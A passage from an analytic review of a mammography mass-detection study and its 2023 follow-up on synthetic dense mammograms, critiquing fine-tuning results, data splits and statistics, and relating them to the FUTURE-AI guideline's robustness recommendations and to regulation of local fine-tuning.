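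Sensitivity was highest in women under 50, at 0.925, and between 0.61 and 0.71 in the older groups, so the younger age of BCDR's patients does not help explain the result. Breast density showed no consistent pattern.

Garrucho and colleagues inspected the missed small masses and found that most had small calcium deposits inside or around them. They reason that the training set did not represent this type of mass. This explanation is plausible and could also apply to the 5-to-10-millimetre group, but they do not report how many Hologic masses had such deposits.

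BCDR's 8-bit image files could also have contributed. If conversion to 8 bits merged similar shades of grey, a faint mass could have lost its contrast with the surrounding tissue. Standardization could not restore that contrast, because remapping gives pixels with the same value the same new value. Large masses would probably be affected less, which fits the table.

The scoring rule may have made the smallest masses look harder to find than they were. A 4-millimetre mass fills only 7% of a 15-millimetre box, below the 10% overlap needed for a hit. A detector trained on larger masses could therefore mark the right spot and still be scored as missing the mass. Garrucho and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

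### Further training on images from the new domain

Transfer learning means training a finished model further on some images from the new domain. Garrucho and colleagues did this separately for each unseen domain, then tested the model on other images from that domain. The table gives the area under the FROC curve before and after transfer learning for the baseline and the MixStyle pipeline.

| Model | Siemens | GE | Philips | INbreast | BCDR |
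|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Baseline, after | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MixStyle pipeline, before | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| MixStyle pipeline, after | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Without any images from the new domain, the MixStyle pipeline beat the fine-tuned baseline in four of the five domains, though only narrowly on Philips. For a hospital with a few dozen annotated mammograms, standardizing the images first may therefore help more than fine-tuning a detector without standardization. The abstract's description of the baseline as state-of-the-art transfer learning is too generous, because the experiment covered only plain fine-tuning on very small sets of images. Other ways of adapting a model might do better.

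BCDR was the exception, with fine-tuning raising the MixStyle pipeline from 0.66 to 0.80 and its sensitivity from 0.728 to 0.873. The pipeline then detected most of the small masses it had missed before. This is good evidence that the 8-bit files still contain enough detail to find most masses. It doesn't show which difference the detector had to adapt to, because training on the new images would have adapted it to small calcified masses, the look of the files and the local experts' way of drawing boxes all at once.

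Fine-tuning lowered the pipeline's scores on Siemens, GE and Philips images by 0.02 each. Garrucho and colleagues link this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses what it had learned when it trains on new data. Measuring forgetting directly would have required testing the fine-tuned models on Hologic images again, and the results include no such scores. Overfitting to a small set of new images is at least as likely an explanation, and drops this small could also be due to chance.

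The paper describes the split inconsistently. In the methods section, 80% of the cases in each domain go to training, 5% to validation and 15% to testing. In the results section, 20% of the images go to fine-tuning and 80% to testing. The confidence intervals fit the 20/80 version, since testing on 15% of the GE images, about 12, would have given a far wider interval. That version leaves roughly 17 GE images and 38 BCDR images for fine-tuning. If the researchers split by image rather than by case, one view of a mass could have been in the fine-tuning set and the other in the test set, which would inflate the gain on BCDR.

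Before fine-tuning, the baseline's sensitivity was 0.886 on the four-fifths of the Siemens domain kept for testing, or about eleven missed masses. In the earlier experiments it was 0.964 on the full domain, or about five missed out of 126. Removing images cannot add missed masses unless the confidence threshold also changes, and a threshold change large enough to explain the gap seems unlikely. Garrucho and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is safer to compare the scores before and after fine-tuning with each other than with those from the earlier experiments.

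## Follow-up work, the FUTURE-AI guideline and later tests, 2023 to 2026

Matching the brightness scale doesn't help detect masses hidden by dense tissue, a problem the Barcelona group studied in a 2023 follow-up. Their detector found 95% of the masses in almost entirely fatty breasts (BI-RADS density category A) but only 82% in extremely dense ones (category D, the highest of four), where it also produced more false positives.

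The group pointed to a shortage of examples, since only 5% of the training images showed extremely dense breasts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector did best on fatty breasts, which were also rare in training, at 9%. Dense tissue can both hide a mass and look like one, so images of dense breasts are probably harder however many a detector trains on.

### Synthetic dense mammograms

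As a remedy, the group made artificial dense mammograms with CycleGAN and added them to the training set. CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs, which suits this problem because nobody has two mammograms of the same breast that differ only in density.

CycleGAN trains two generators together. Generator *G* turns a fatty-looking mammogram *x* into a dense-looking one, and generator *F* turns a dense mammogram *y* into a fatty one. Each has an opposing network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell its output from real images. The generators improve by fooling the discriminators, but that alone would let *G* produce a convincing dense breast unrelated to the original. A second penalty therefore compares each image with the result of a round trip through both generators:

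Cycle loss = average |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + average |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|

The group gave this penalty ten times the weight of the fooling penalty. If a generator moved or erased anatomy, the original image would be harder to recover when translated back.

They trained five CycleGAN models on healthy mammograms only, because generators trained on images with tumours can learn to generate false tumours. Two models used Hologic images from OPTIMAM, one for each standard view, and two used Hologic images from CSAW, a Swedish screening database. BCDR had too few images to split by view, so the fifth model covered both views with 40 fatty and 58 extremely dense mammograms.

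The group then ran mammograms with annotated masses through the generators and kept the experts' original bounding boxes. These boxes remain valid only if the generators preserve the masses. The group checked by eye that the masses were preserved, but reported no measurement.

### Gains in dense breasts and on INbreast

The detector was again Deformable DETR with ResNet-50. The group trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They tested training sets with and without real mammograms of extremely dense breasts, and four mixtures of synthetic images. The table gives FROC areas for the best mixture in each case.

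| Training images | Real extremely dense images in training | Test images | No synthetic images | Best synthetic mixture | Source of the best generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | No | Hologic, extremely dense | 0.797 | 0.810 | All three databases |
| Hologic | No | INbreast | 0.815 | 0.857 | BCDR |
| Hologic | Yes | Hologic, extremely dense | 0.806 | 0.811 | BCDR |
| Hologic | Yes | INbreast | 0.847 | 0.862 | OPTIMAM |
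| INbreast | No | Hologic, extremely dense | 0.426 | 0.454 | OPTIMAM |
| INbreast | Yes | Hologic, extremely dense | 0.446 | 0.488 | OPTIMAM |

When the group trained on the large Hologic set, the method produced gains of only 0.012 and 0.005 on extremely dense Hologic images, its main target, and neither gain was statistically significant. The gains on INbreast were larger, and the group concluded that synthetic images helped the detector generalise to new domains.

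The largest of those gains, from 0.815 to 0.857, may not have come from density. Only 8 of INbreast's 107 images show extremely dense breasts, so better detection in such breasts can't easily account for it. The generator used in that test had also trained on BCDR, which comes from the same hospital and scanner model as INbreast. The group observes that its generators copied the look of their training database along with the density. The detector may therefore have benefited from training on Hologic mammograms redrawn in something like INbreast's style, in which case INbreast was no longer a fully unseen domain.

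The same applies to the detectors trained on INbreast. Their best generators had been trained on OPTIMAM's Hologic images, the domain of the test set. The result is still useful because screening programmes have plenty of healthy mammograms, which need no bounding boxes, so a hospital might be able to adapt a detector to its own scanner without annotating any masses. But it doesn't show that a detector can generalise to a scanner whose images were not used in training.

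The cleanest evidence for generalisation comes from detectors trained on Hologic images plus synthetic images from OPTIMAM generators, because no Portuguese images were used in training. These detectors gained 0.019 on INbreast without real extremely dense images in training and 0.015 with them. Intensity scale standardization had helped far more on INbreast in 2022, but the follow-up did not use it, so it's unknown whether adding synthetic images would improve results further.

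Adding roughly 40 real mammograms of extremely dense breasts to the Hologic training set raised the INbreast score from 0.815 to 0.847, which is about as good as the result with synthetic images.

More variety did not always improve the results. When the group trained on INbreast with its few real extremely dense images, adding synthetic images from all three databases lowered the score from 0.446 to 0.397. This mixture had three synthetic images for every real one, while the other mixtures had one, so the number of synthetic images could have caused the drop.

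The p-values in the follow-up are a poor guide to which of these differences are real. The group calculated them over a range of up to 10 false positives per image, but the FROC areas cover only 0 to 1. In one comparison the area fell by 0.001 with a p-value of 0.006, while in another it rose by 0.012 with a p-value of 0.07. The group also chose the best of four mixtures after seeing the test results, which somewhat inflates the gains.

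### Whether doctors could spot the synthetic images

Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated how sure they were that each of 180 mammograms, half of them synthetic, was real or fake. The researchers summarised the ratings as a ROC AUC, which is higher the better a reader told the two apart.

| Generator's training database | View from above | Angled view |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM | 0.615 | 0.743 |
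| CSAW | 0.675 | 0.704 |
| BCDR | 0.824 | 0.954 |

The readers struggled with the OPTIMAM images taken from above but had almost no trouble with the angled BCDR ones. Each average rests on about 30 images per reader, so small differences mean little. Common giveaways were clumps of glandular tissue beside the chest muscle, small dark holes and distorted nipples.

The group made the test easier for the generators by shrinking the images to at most 532 pixels high, to hide the blur and checkerboard patterns that such generators leave behind. This was reasonable for testing whether the anatomy was plausible, but the detector trained on larger images, in which those flaws could remain.

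The realism of the synthetic images was also a poor predictor of how much they improved detection. The BCDR generator made the least convincing images but produced the largest gain on INbreast. The group found no consistent link between detection gains and the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much a set of synthetic images differs from a set of real ones.

The follow-up describes the BCDR images inconsistently, as images from a digital Siemens scanner in the methods section and as old digitised films in the discussion. The first description is more likely because the named scanner is a digital system. If the images were digitised films, that would be another possible reason for the detectors' poor results on BCDR in 2022.

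### The study's place in the consensus guideline

The robustness advice in FUTURE-AI predates the mammography study, which cites the 2021 version. The later consensus guideline, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in the *BMJ* in February 2025, cites the study.

Lekadir and colleagues developed the consensus version with a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote over several rounds until they largely agree. They began with the 55 recommendations from 2021 and widened the scope from medical imaging to healthcare in general. They used an online survey of the consortium, which then had 72 members, to help cut the list to 22 recommendations, and later expanded it to 30. Another 44 experts from outside the consortium gave feedback, and the group addressed the remaining disputes in four online meetings in June 2023. In the final vote, fewer than 5% of the 117 experts disagreed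 with any recommendation.

In the preprint, Lekadir and colleagues cite the 2022 study once, as an example of domain adaptation in a list of ways to make a model more robust. They report none of its results. The *BMJ* version keeps the list, with a reference at the same point.

The label "domain adaptation" doesn't fit the 2022 study very well, because it normally means adjusting a model with images from the new domain, which most of the study's experiments deliberately avoided. The study's strongest result belongs under data harmonisation, another item on the list, but there the preprint cites a paper on intensity standardization for MRI instead.

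The dates also suggest that the study did not shape the recommendations. According to the preprint's timeline, the panel had a list of 30 by July 2022, and the study's journal issue is dated October 2022. Examples of methods came later, when Lekadir and colleagues circulated a draft manuscript. Lekadir, Kushibar and Díaz worked on both projects, so they could have brought what they learned from the mammography study into the discussions, but the published accounts of the process don't mention it.

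The 2023 follow-up has a clearer role in the consensus guideline, which cites it for breast density as an example of an application-specific source of bias. The guideline recommends that developers look for such sources in addition to standard attributes such as age and sex. The gap between 95% and 82% sensitivity supports that use of the follow-up. The follow-up is much weaker evidence that developers can correct the bias, because the gains on extremely dense Hologic images were so small.

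Checking for this bias at a new hospital also requires reliable density labels. In 2025, Hickman and colleagues tested a density model trained on Hologic images and found it barely better than guessing on GE images. A hospital that used such a model to audit its mass detector could sort breasts into the wrong density groups and miss the bias. Density software therefore needs to be tested on the local scanner first.

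### How the recommendations fit the mammography results

Lekadir and colleagues recommend three steps for robustness. Developers should first list the sources of variation, then train on data that represent them, and finally test the model under realistic conditions and fix what fails. The panel rated all three steps as "highly recommended", even for research prototypes.

The first recommendation, Robustness 1, fits the scanner results well. Its practical steps cover differences in equipment, imaging protocols and operators, as well as image noise and unusual settings such as emergency units. A developer who followed them would have expected trouble on GE and Philips images. The steps do not cover the mix of cases, though on BCDR the detector missed most masses under 5 millimetres. Robustness 3 lists patients among the sources of variation, but it applies after the developer has chosen the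 training data.

Robustness 2 is a recommendation to train on representative data. An earlier draft said "diverse, heterogeneous data", but the panel changed the wording because many experts found "heterogeneous" ambiguous and thought representative data would better capture the features of a population. The mammography results give some support to the change, because a training set could be very heterogeneous, with images from every manufacturer's scanners, and still contain almost no small masses.

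Representative training data may not be enough to give similar accuracy in every group, though. About 7% of women aged 40 or older have extremely dense breasts, close to the 5% in the Hologic training images, but the detector still did worse on them. A developer who wants similar accuracy across groups may need to collect more of the difficult cases than a representative sample would contain. The recommendation allows for this, since it also calls for enriching the training data.

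The 2022 study does not show how much training on images from several manufacturers' scanners would have helped, because its main experiments trained on images from only one. Its closest evidence is the gain on BCDR from fine-tuning on a small set of local images.

Robustness 3 covers testing and repair. It suggests regularisation (ways to prevent overfitting), data augmentation, data harmonisation and domain adaptation as repairs, without ranking them. The choice mattered in the 2022 mammography study, where standardization was the best single technique and RandConv, a form of augmentation, did more harm than good. The 2023 preprint recommended that developers implement such measures. The *BMJ* version recommends that they also test them, which could catch a harmful one such as RandConv.

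The lack of ranking was deliberate. After the first survey, the panel discarded recommendations that had drawn considerable negative feedback, particularly those that prescribed specific methods. Harmonisation was a separate recommendation in 2021 and is now one of several examples. This change is defensible, because the guideline now covers fields ranging from genetics to health records, and because even standardization did not improve performance on BCDR. However, the consensus version gives mammography developers less practical help than the 2021 version did.

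Two recommendations deal with new hospitals. Both concern universality, a tool's ability to work outside the setting where developers built it. Universality 3 calls for tests on external datasets and, unless the tool is meant for a single centre, clinical evaluation at several sites. The 2022 results strongly support this recommendation, because ATSS and PAA performed almost identically on Hologic images and only the external tests revealed the large gap between them.

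Under Universality 4, each hospital that uses the tool should check it again locally, and recalibrate or fine-tune it if performance has dropped. The panel had argued over whether evaluation should be multicentre or local, and the final list includes both. That seems right for mammography, because a hospital with BCDR's patients could not have learned from good average results across five unseen domains that the detector would miss so many of their small masses. Fine-tuning only when performance has dropped is also sensible, since in 2022 fine-tuning helped the MixStyle pipeline only on BCDR.

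### Regulation and local fine-tuning

A hospital may not be allowed to modify an AI tool that performs poorly on its own data. In the 2024 version of the preprint, Lekadir and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation and fine-tuning, but write that current regulations prevent changes after release because such changes would formally invalidate the manufacturer's original validation. They want future rules to allow local adaptation within acceptance criteria set in advance. The restriction may not be equally strict everywhere, since they also note in the *BMJ* version that AI regulations vary by jurisdiction and over time.

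Of the 2022 remedies, fine-tuning on local images falls under this restriction because it changes the detector's weights. Standardization does not require changing the weights, and a manufacturer can fix the standard histogram before release and validate it as part of the product. Where regulators block later changes, hospitals could still use standardization, which worked on GE, Philips and INbreast images, but they would lose fine-tuning, the remedy that worked on BCDR.
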